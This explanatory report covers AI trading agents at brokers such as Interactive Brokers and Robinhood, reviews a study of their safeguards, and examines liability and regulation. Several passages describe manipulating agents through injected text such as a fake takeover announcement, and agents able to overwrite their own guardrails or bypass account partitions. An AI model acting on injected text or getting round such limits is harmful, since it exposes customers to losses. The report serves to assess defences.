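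The new mode replaces trade confirmation with a separate account, which Interactive Brokers calls an AI Partition. The client moves cash into it from the main account but can't transfer existing shares. The agent can trade stocks and stock options there, but it can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. Every order expires at the end of the day. Interactive Brokers also slows the agent's orders but doesn't say by how much.

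These rules should limit losses to the cash in the partition, because selling an uncovered call requires margin. The largest possible loss is therefore smaller in the unsupervised mode than in the supervised one. Part of the difference comes from who can use the unsupervised mode. Only individual accounts without margin qualify, so no one can turn on Autonomous Trading in a margin account that allows uncovered calls.

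Clients also had to qualify by carrying out at least 10 trades of $100 or more over two weeks while approving each one, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*. This gives clients some practice with the agent, but only completed trades count, so a client who approves every draft can qualify sooner than one who rejects the bad ones.

A newer page, Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, adds a 12-question test as an alternative and doesn't mention the $100 minimum. The test removes the incentive to approve trades just to qualify, but a client who passes it may never have seen how their agent behaves.

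The same page contains a warning that linking an AI provider, "including browser-based and similar agents", gives those agents full control of the account with no limits, which is hard to reconcile with the partition. The warning most likely concerns agents that log in to the website as the client, because they don't use the connection that enforces the partition. The partition therefore probably doesn't protect the rest of a client's money from an agent that has the client's password.

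As at Robinhood, revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel its open orders. The client has to cancel them, but any they miss expire by the end of the day.

### Robinhood's conflicting descriptions of options orders

Wang and Saxena found two official accounts of which options trades agents can place at Robinhood. A support article describes agents placing "long" options orders, which would mean they can only buy. The order tool's description lists covered calls and cash-secured puts for customers with Level 2 approval, and capped-loss spreads for those with Level 3. It doesn't offer uncovered options at either level.

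Wang and Saxena scored the tool description because it documents what the agent can request. If Robinhood's servers accept only purchases, the most an agent can lose on an option is the premium.

Other sources don't settle the question. Finder, citing Robinhood's documentation, reports that agents can place "long equities, options and crypto orders", where "long" could apply to all three or only to equities. Robinhood's *Placing an options trade* lists covered calls at Level 2 and limited-risk spreads at Level 3. This matches the tool, but the page describes what customers can trade, and agents may have narrower permissions.

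Robinhood warns on its agent page that some multi-leg options strategies can lose more than the original investment. This isn't strong evidence that agents can use these strategies, because Robinhood included a similar warning on its agent support page in June, when agents could trade only stocks.

An agent in a cash account can't lose more than the account holds, whether it buys options or sells cash-secured puts. But Robinhood's *Options investing* states that cash accounts don't support Level 3 trading, which spreads require. A customer who wants the agent to trade capped-loss spreads therefore has to give up the cash-only account, which is the stronger protection.

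### Limits on orders but not on information

Wang and Saxena report that 10 of the 22 systems that can place orders enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model. That figure probably overstates how many have a limit in code, because their definition also gives full credit for mandatory human approval. The published evidence for Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Vida describes approval but no cap on an order's size or loss. Without those three, seven systems remain, and tastytrade is the only broker among them.

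Of the seven order-placing systems that appear to have a full limit other than a person's approval, five come from the nine projects that Wang and Saxena chose for variety. Only two are among the 15 order-placing systems in the groups they covered completely.

An order-size cap can miss an uncovered option, as the earlier example showed, so a maximum-loss check matters more for options. Alpaca, Robinhood and two small open-source projects get full credit for this check. Alpaca's connection doesn't check whether an option is covered, but the brokerage behind it rejects every uncovered order. This protects all the contest projects that trade through Alpaca, regardless of the quality of their code.

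Where a limit is stored also matters. The open-source agent OpenProphet has several guardrails, but they are all stored in one set of data that the agent can overwrite with a single call.

The two best-protected systems, alpaca-options-agent and Agentic-Trader, each enforce eight of the 18 safeguards outside the model. They have zero and three stars, respectively. In alpaca-options-agent, code checks each trade before passing it to the model, which can only veto it. The program sends both halves of a spread as one order, so a spread can't open with only its risky half. The program has traded only with pretend money. No broker's interface enforces more than three of the safeguards.

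None of the 26 systems gets full credit for checking who wrote the text the agent reads, and none compares market data with an independent source. Eight partly address the source of a text by giving the model an instruction. A system that checked sources could reject the fake takeover announcement in the earlier example. The check wouldn't help with a real article that gives accurate but one-sided advice.

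This result is a little harsh on the brokers. If a customer's agent reads a forum post and then sends an order to Webull, Webull never sees the post and can't check who wrote it. The AI application or the agent's developer is much better placed to check. The missing check on market data may also matter less when the agent uses a broker's own quotes, which Wang and Saxena assume to be honest, than when it takes a price or volatility figure from a website or outside tool.

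### How reliable the counts are

Wang and Saxena scored documents and code without testing how the systems behave when they run. Their scores can therefore be too low, because an undocumented safeguard gets no credit even if it works, or too high, because a documented one gets credit even if a particular customer has turned it off. Undocumented safeguards are probably most common at brokers, which have reasons to keep some of their risk controls private.

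One person scored the first 13 systems, and Wang and Saxena scored the other 13 with help from a language model. A second pass, also with a model's help, rechecked the most important scores for those 13. No second person scored the systems independently, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

Some of the scores are debatable. For example, openalgo, the most popular open-source platform in the sample, is listed among the seven systems with a weak gate, but the evidence for its score describes orders that go straight to the broker with no approval step. Moving it to the ten systems with no gate would change the split to six and eleven and leave the total at 17. Wang and Saxena give a quotation and its location for each score, which makes mistakes like this easier to find.

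The sample also covers only systems that can handle options. An agent that buys shares with cash can't lose an unlimited amount, so "13 of 26" doesn't describe AI trading agents in general. Nor does the sample include private trading firms' systems. The findings about gates and unchecked information probably apply more widely, because many of the same connections also support stock or crypto trading.

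### What Wang and Saxena recommend

Wang and Saxena make five recommendations to brokers and six to developers. One change by a broker can protect every agent on its platform. They first propose that brokers require a separate options approval for agents, which would limit agents to orders with capped losses unless the customer approved more. They estimate that excluding uncovered options would remove the unlimited losses at six of the eight brokers without any change to the agents' code.

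This would work only if brokers took the new approval seriously. In 2021, the US brokerage regulator FINRA found that Robinhood had used "option account approval bots" with limited human oversight to approve customers for options trading.

The remaining advice for brokers combines controls described earlier: a maximum-loss check on the whole order and on each half of a spread, confirmation through a separate channel, price collars, and limits on order size and frequency. Each agent would also have its own account, which would have a cap that includes borrowed money and no access to the main account's buying power. Interactive Brokers' partition already has several of these features but omits confirmation by design.

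Wang and Saxena describe six kinds of manipulation, and a ban on uncovered options would block only the one that can cause an unlimited loss. An attacker could still manipulate an agent into buying an option that is overpriced or expires too soon, and the customer could lose everything they paid for it.

Developers can reduce that risk by making the agent recalculate volatility and similar figures from current option prices instead of trusting an article's numbers. Only three of the 26 systems do this fully outside the model. Wang and Saxena also advise developers to treat all outside text as possibly written by an attacker, to separate the part of the system that reads it from the part that places orders, and to set position sizes in code. Agents should avoid thinly traded options and vary the timing and size of their orders so that other traders can't easily predict them.

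Before release, developers should test their agent against the six kinds of manipulation in a paper-trading account and publish the worst loss each resulting order could cause. None of the 26 systems has a documented full test of this kind, and four have a partial one. For future studies, Wang and Saxena propose running the same tests on many agents and comparing the maximum loss of each agent's order with and without the manipulated text. A test that recorded only whether the agent switched from buying to selling would miss an order that left out the protective half of a spread.

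## Who bears the loss, and what regulators require

When an agent makes a bad trade, the customer loses the money unless somebody else has to compensate them. Brokers' terms give customers little basis for claiming compensation, and US regulators haven't said how existing investor protections apply when an outside agent places the order.

### What customers agree to

Robinhood tells customers who connect an outside agent, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents." It also makes them responsible for monitoring their positions and making sure the agent works as intended. In the same disclosure, it warns that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so customers may find it hard to meet that responsibility.

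Finder compared the disclosures of five platforms in August and found that all of them leave investment risk with the customer:

| Platform | What the customer is responsible for | How the company describes its own role |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk from the agent's trades | Doesn't control, supervise or audit outside agents |
| Public | Judging whether a strategy is suitable and checking instructions before activation | Keeps the agent's actions inside one brokerage environment |
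| Coinbase for Agents | All of their own trading activity | Provides outputs that are "not investment advice" |
| Webull | Verifying order details and monitoring positions | Accepts no liability for losses from AI-directed decisions |
| SoFi's Composer | The final decision on every trade | Doesn't recommend or monitor investments unless it agrees to in writing |

Interactive Brokers gets a similar result from the design of its standard mode. Because clients submit each order themselves, they would struggle to argue later that they never authorized it. Clients who use the newer Autonomous Trading mode authorize the agent but not each order.

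Robinhood's position on customer responsibility is easier to defend for outside agents than for its own. In August, the company said that customers are "solely responsible for how the agents are built" (Adoni, 2026, *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*). A month later, it launched agents inside its own app. A customer whose in-app agent misreads "Buy $200 of Ford stock" didn't build that agent and may have dealt only with Robinhood.

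Coinbase's second product, Coinbase Advisor, has a different legal status. Coinbase registered it with the SEC as an investment adviser, which makes it a fiduciary that has to act in the client's interest. Finder reports that Coinbase Advisor needs the user's approval before any action, and that Coinbase still says the product can't "replace your judgment for your trades".

A broker can't use its terms to escape every duty. The Securities Exchange Act voids any agreement in which a customer waives the broker's compliance with the act or the rules made under it. The terms also may not cover the broker's own mistakes. If a customer approves an order for 10 shares and a fault in the broker's software sends an order for 40, the customer has a strong argument that they didn't accept the risk of the extra 30.

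Making that argument could take a while. Most US brokerage agreements send disputes to arbitration run by the brokerage regulator FINRA. One panel's decision doesn't bind later panels, so one customer's win may not make it easier for others to recover their losses.

### What SIPC covers

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a US nonprofit, doesn't pay for an agent's bad trades. According to Finder, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash, if a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice.

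Suppose an agent spends $5,000 of a customer's money on shares whose total value then falls to $2,000. If the broker fails and the shares are missing, SIPC would try to restore the shares or their current value, but the customer would still be down $3,000. If the broker stays in business, SIPC has no role, even if the agent bought the shares because it misread the customer's instruction.

SIPC's $500,000 limit applies to each customer, so an ordinary individual account and a second one for an agent would presumably share it. The agent can also move money into assets that SIPC doesn't protect. Robinhood says that crypto held through its crypto company has no SIPC protection and no federal deposit insurance. When an agent sells $2,000 of stock to buy bitcoin, the customer therefore loses protection for that money against a broker's failure, and the order ticket may not mention it.

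### What a confirmation click means

Robinhood tells customers who use agents that "all investment decisions are yours." This position is defensible because the customer chooses the agent, decides how much money to give it and can reject its orders. Somebody who buys a stock because of a newspaper column can't ask their broker for a refund, and an agent's proposal could be seen as another kind of tip.

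Refunds would also encourage customers to take risks at the broker's expense. Suppose a customer approves two risky orders, and one gains $200 while the other loses $200. If the customer could keep the gain and get the loss refunded by blaming the agent, they would end up $200 ahead and the broker would cover the loss.

The argument against holding customers liable for orders they approve is that consent means little if they can't judge the order. In the experiments described earlier, people approved most of the agents' requests and often missed the dangerous ones. If clicking "approve" makes the customer liable, the broker also has less reason to improve the approval screen.

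How much responsibility a customer takes on by confirming a trade should depend on what went wrong. If the customer asked for 10 shares and the ticket shows 100, it's fair to expect the customer to notice. If the ticket shows the $250 received for selling an uncovered put but omits the possible $9,750 loss, the broker could have calculated and displayed that loss. If the agent acted on a fake press release, the customer and the broker both saw an ordinary order, and the agent's developer had the best chance of preventing the mistake. Under the terms Finder reviewed, the customer bears the loss in all of these cases.

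The customer may also click to approve long before the trade. Public's customers approve each agent before it goes live, so they agree to a strategy without knowing which orders the agent will place. That seems fair for a fixed monthly purchase of an index fund, but the approval is much weaker evidence of consent when the agent reads the news and picks the stocks itself.

Settling a dispute fairly would require a record of what the customer asked for, what the agent read and what the approval screen showed. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. But customers talk to an outside agent in another company's application, so Robinhood might need the customer or the AI company to supply a record of the conversation.

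### The brokers' case and the advisers' objections

Brokers say agents give ordinary people tools that only professionals used to have. Robinhood's Vlad Tenev told CNBC that "every capability a human can do will be available to an AI agent", according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. Coinbase compares using its version to giving the agent a gift card instead of full access to an account. The comparison fits a customer who sets up an isolated portfolio, but not one who connects their main account and sets no limits.

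Financial advisers interviewed for The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors* worry most about false confidence. Robert Persichitte, who founded the advisory firm Delagify Financial, said the product makes people feel they have researched their investments well. Users also tend to get the answers they want from models. A customer who asks whether a favorite stock is a good buy may get a persuasive yes and then be asked to approve the order.

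Another adviser, Alex Caswell, doubts that agents can find profitable trades, because any advantage would quickly disappear if everyone asked the same tool the same questions. This is a good argument against using an agent to pick stocks, but not against using one to keep 80% of a customer's account in one fund and 20% in another, since rebalancing doesn't depend on outguessing other investors.

Matt Chancey, founder of Tax Alpha Companies, objects to Robinhood's incentives. The broker earns money when customers trade, so an agent that trades without asking could earn it more. Chancey said the investor doesn't get smarter, but the platform gets better at keeping customers.

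Robinhood lets customers require approval for trades and disconnect the agent, but neither feature shows them how much the agent's trading has cost them. A monthly statement comparing the agent's results, after trading costs, with those of a simple index fund would help customers judge its performance.

Many advisers charge a percentage of the money they manage, so they earn less if clients move money to an agent. That's a reason to check their claims, but evidence on trading apps independently supports the worry about excessive trading.

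### Schwab and JPMorgan restrict outside agents

Charles Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts on an October 14 earnings call, "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients." Schwab holds $13.3 trillion in client assets. According to Bill Pan's report in The Epoch Times, Wurster objects to agents that use a client's credentials without Schwab's own controls.

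Interactive Brokers warns its clients about the same kind of agent. Schwab plans to offer outside models a controlled MCP connection instead, which could let them look up balances and research but not move money. This sounds closer to IG Australia's read-only link than to Robinhood's. Schwab is also introducing its own assistant, Charley, which can answer questions and do some administrative tasks.

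JPMorgan Chase also restricts which outside agents can enter its systems. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," chief executive Jamie Dimon said on the bank's October 13 earnings call. He said customers who give outside agents access to their accounts should understand that "there's a liability transfer". Dimon was talking about bank accounts, but under the brokers' terms customers also take on the risk when they grant access, before the agent has proposed anything.

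Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September of an "agentic bank run", in which AI assistants keep moving customers' cash to whichever account pays the most. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%. A customer who moved $10,000 from an account paying 0.1% to one paying 4% would earn another $390 a year, and the bank would lose a low-cost deposit. Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the prospect "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online.

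Robinhood may gain from letting agents trade, and banks may gain from keeping them out, so neither policy is good evidence of how safe the agents are. Interactive Brokers has two modes, and its policy falls between theirs.

### What binds US brokers

No single federal law divides responsibility for an agent's mistakes among its developer, the company that offers it and the user, but brokers must still follow their existing rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each member firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. The market access rule requires controls on orders, though mainly to protect brokers and markets.

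Regulation Best Interest, an SEC rule that could matter more to customers, requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a trade or an investment strategy. A broker can argue that an outside agent's proposal isn't the broker's recommendation. That argument is weaker when the agent is inside the broker's own app, especially if it helps choose the strategy. If regulators decided that such an agent makes recommendations for the broker, the broker would still owe this duty even if the customer clicked to approve the trade.

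FINRA has published nonbinding advice about agents. In *GenAI*, a new chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended and make decisions that are hard to trace. It also warns that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialized financial work. It suggests that firms consider where to involve a person and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

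FINRA's report lists practices that firms "may want to consider", and FINRA states in the introduction that the report creates no new legal requirements. Finder describes the report in stronger terms, as putting the burden on firms to set up a framework for supervising agents.

The advice is also mainly about AI that firms use themselves. For example, FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs and record which version of a model they used. Robinhood could do this for its in-app agents, but it would be much harder for an outside agent because the broker may never see its prompts.

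Greg Ruppert's post for FINRA, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, includes "trade execution agents" among the types of agents that firms are starting to explore. FINRA doesn't plan to treat them as a special case. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said on October 15, "The supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

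Keeping the same rules prevents a broker from escaping a duty by adding AI, but it leaves unclear how closely the broker should supervise software that the customer chose and another company runs.

### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On June 23, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins to ask whether using an outside agent can "alter, limit, or absolve" a broker's obligations (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked when an AI agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether Congress needs to pass a new law.

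Several of the 13 questions are about the controls. The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had required or recommended funding limits, order-size limits, trade approval procedures, transaction logs or a process for customer disputes. They also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risks of prompt injection and of many similar agents making the same trades at once.

The signatories asked for answers by July 31. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (on the blog elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public response by August 13, and Finder knew of none later that month. The SEC may have answered privately. The signatories belong to the minority party in the House, so they can't compel a reply on their own.

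Atkins's other statements suggest he is reluctant to write special rules for AI. In March, he said that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium" and warned against answering every new technology with prescriptive mandates, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chairman Atkins On AI*. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) argues that the SEC can stifle innovation if it treats novelty as suspect. His *Statement by Chair Atkins on the 2026 Regulatory Agenda* covers crypto, public listings and private markets but doesn't mention AI agents.

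The lawmakers also asked the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on brokers and advisers that use predictive technology. The proposal would have required firms to eliminate or neutralize conflicts that put their interests ahead of investors', a concern close to Chancey's complaint about Robinhood. Katten's *SEC Releases Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* notes that the SEC has formally withdrawn the proposal, so it never took effect.

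A newer bill in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act, wouldn't fill the gap because it covers hacking by AI agents. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced it in October. Pan reports that developers could be liable if they knew an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. The bill might cover an agent that broke into an exchange, but not one that bought the wrong stock with its owner's permission.

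### India's rules for retail algorithms

Four national regulators elsewhere, apparently Britain's, have also said that under existing rules organizations remain responsible for the agents they deploy (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). That is clear enough when a bank runs its own agent, but when a customer connects Claude to a broker, it is less obvious who has deployed it.

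India has more specific rules. In February 2025, its securities regulator, SEBI, issued a binding circular on algorithmic trading by retail investors. When a company supplies trading algorithms through a broker's connection, SEBI treats the company as the broker's agent in the legal sense, meaning that it acts on the broker's behalf. The broker must also handle customers' complaints about algorithmic trading. Robinhood takes nearly the opposite position by treating an outside AI agent as the customer's own tool.

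Suppliers must register their algorithms with the exchange, and each algorithmic order carries an identifier so the exchange can trace it. If users can't see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, its supplier must also register as a research analyst.

Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if the algorithms send orders faster than a rate the exchanges initially set at ten per second. An AI agent that checks a stock every five minutes would stay far below that rate. It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI would count as the supplier of an algorithm when a customer uses a general-purpose model to trade. Even if one did, registration is designed for algorithms that follow the same logic from one day to the next, and an AI agent may not.
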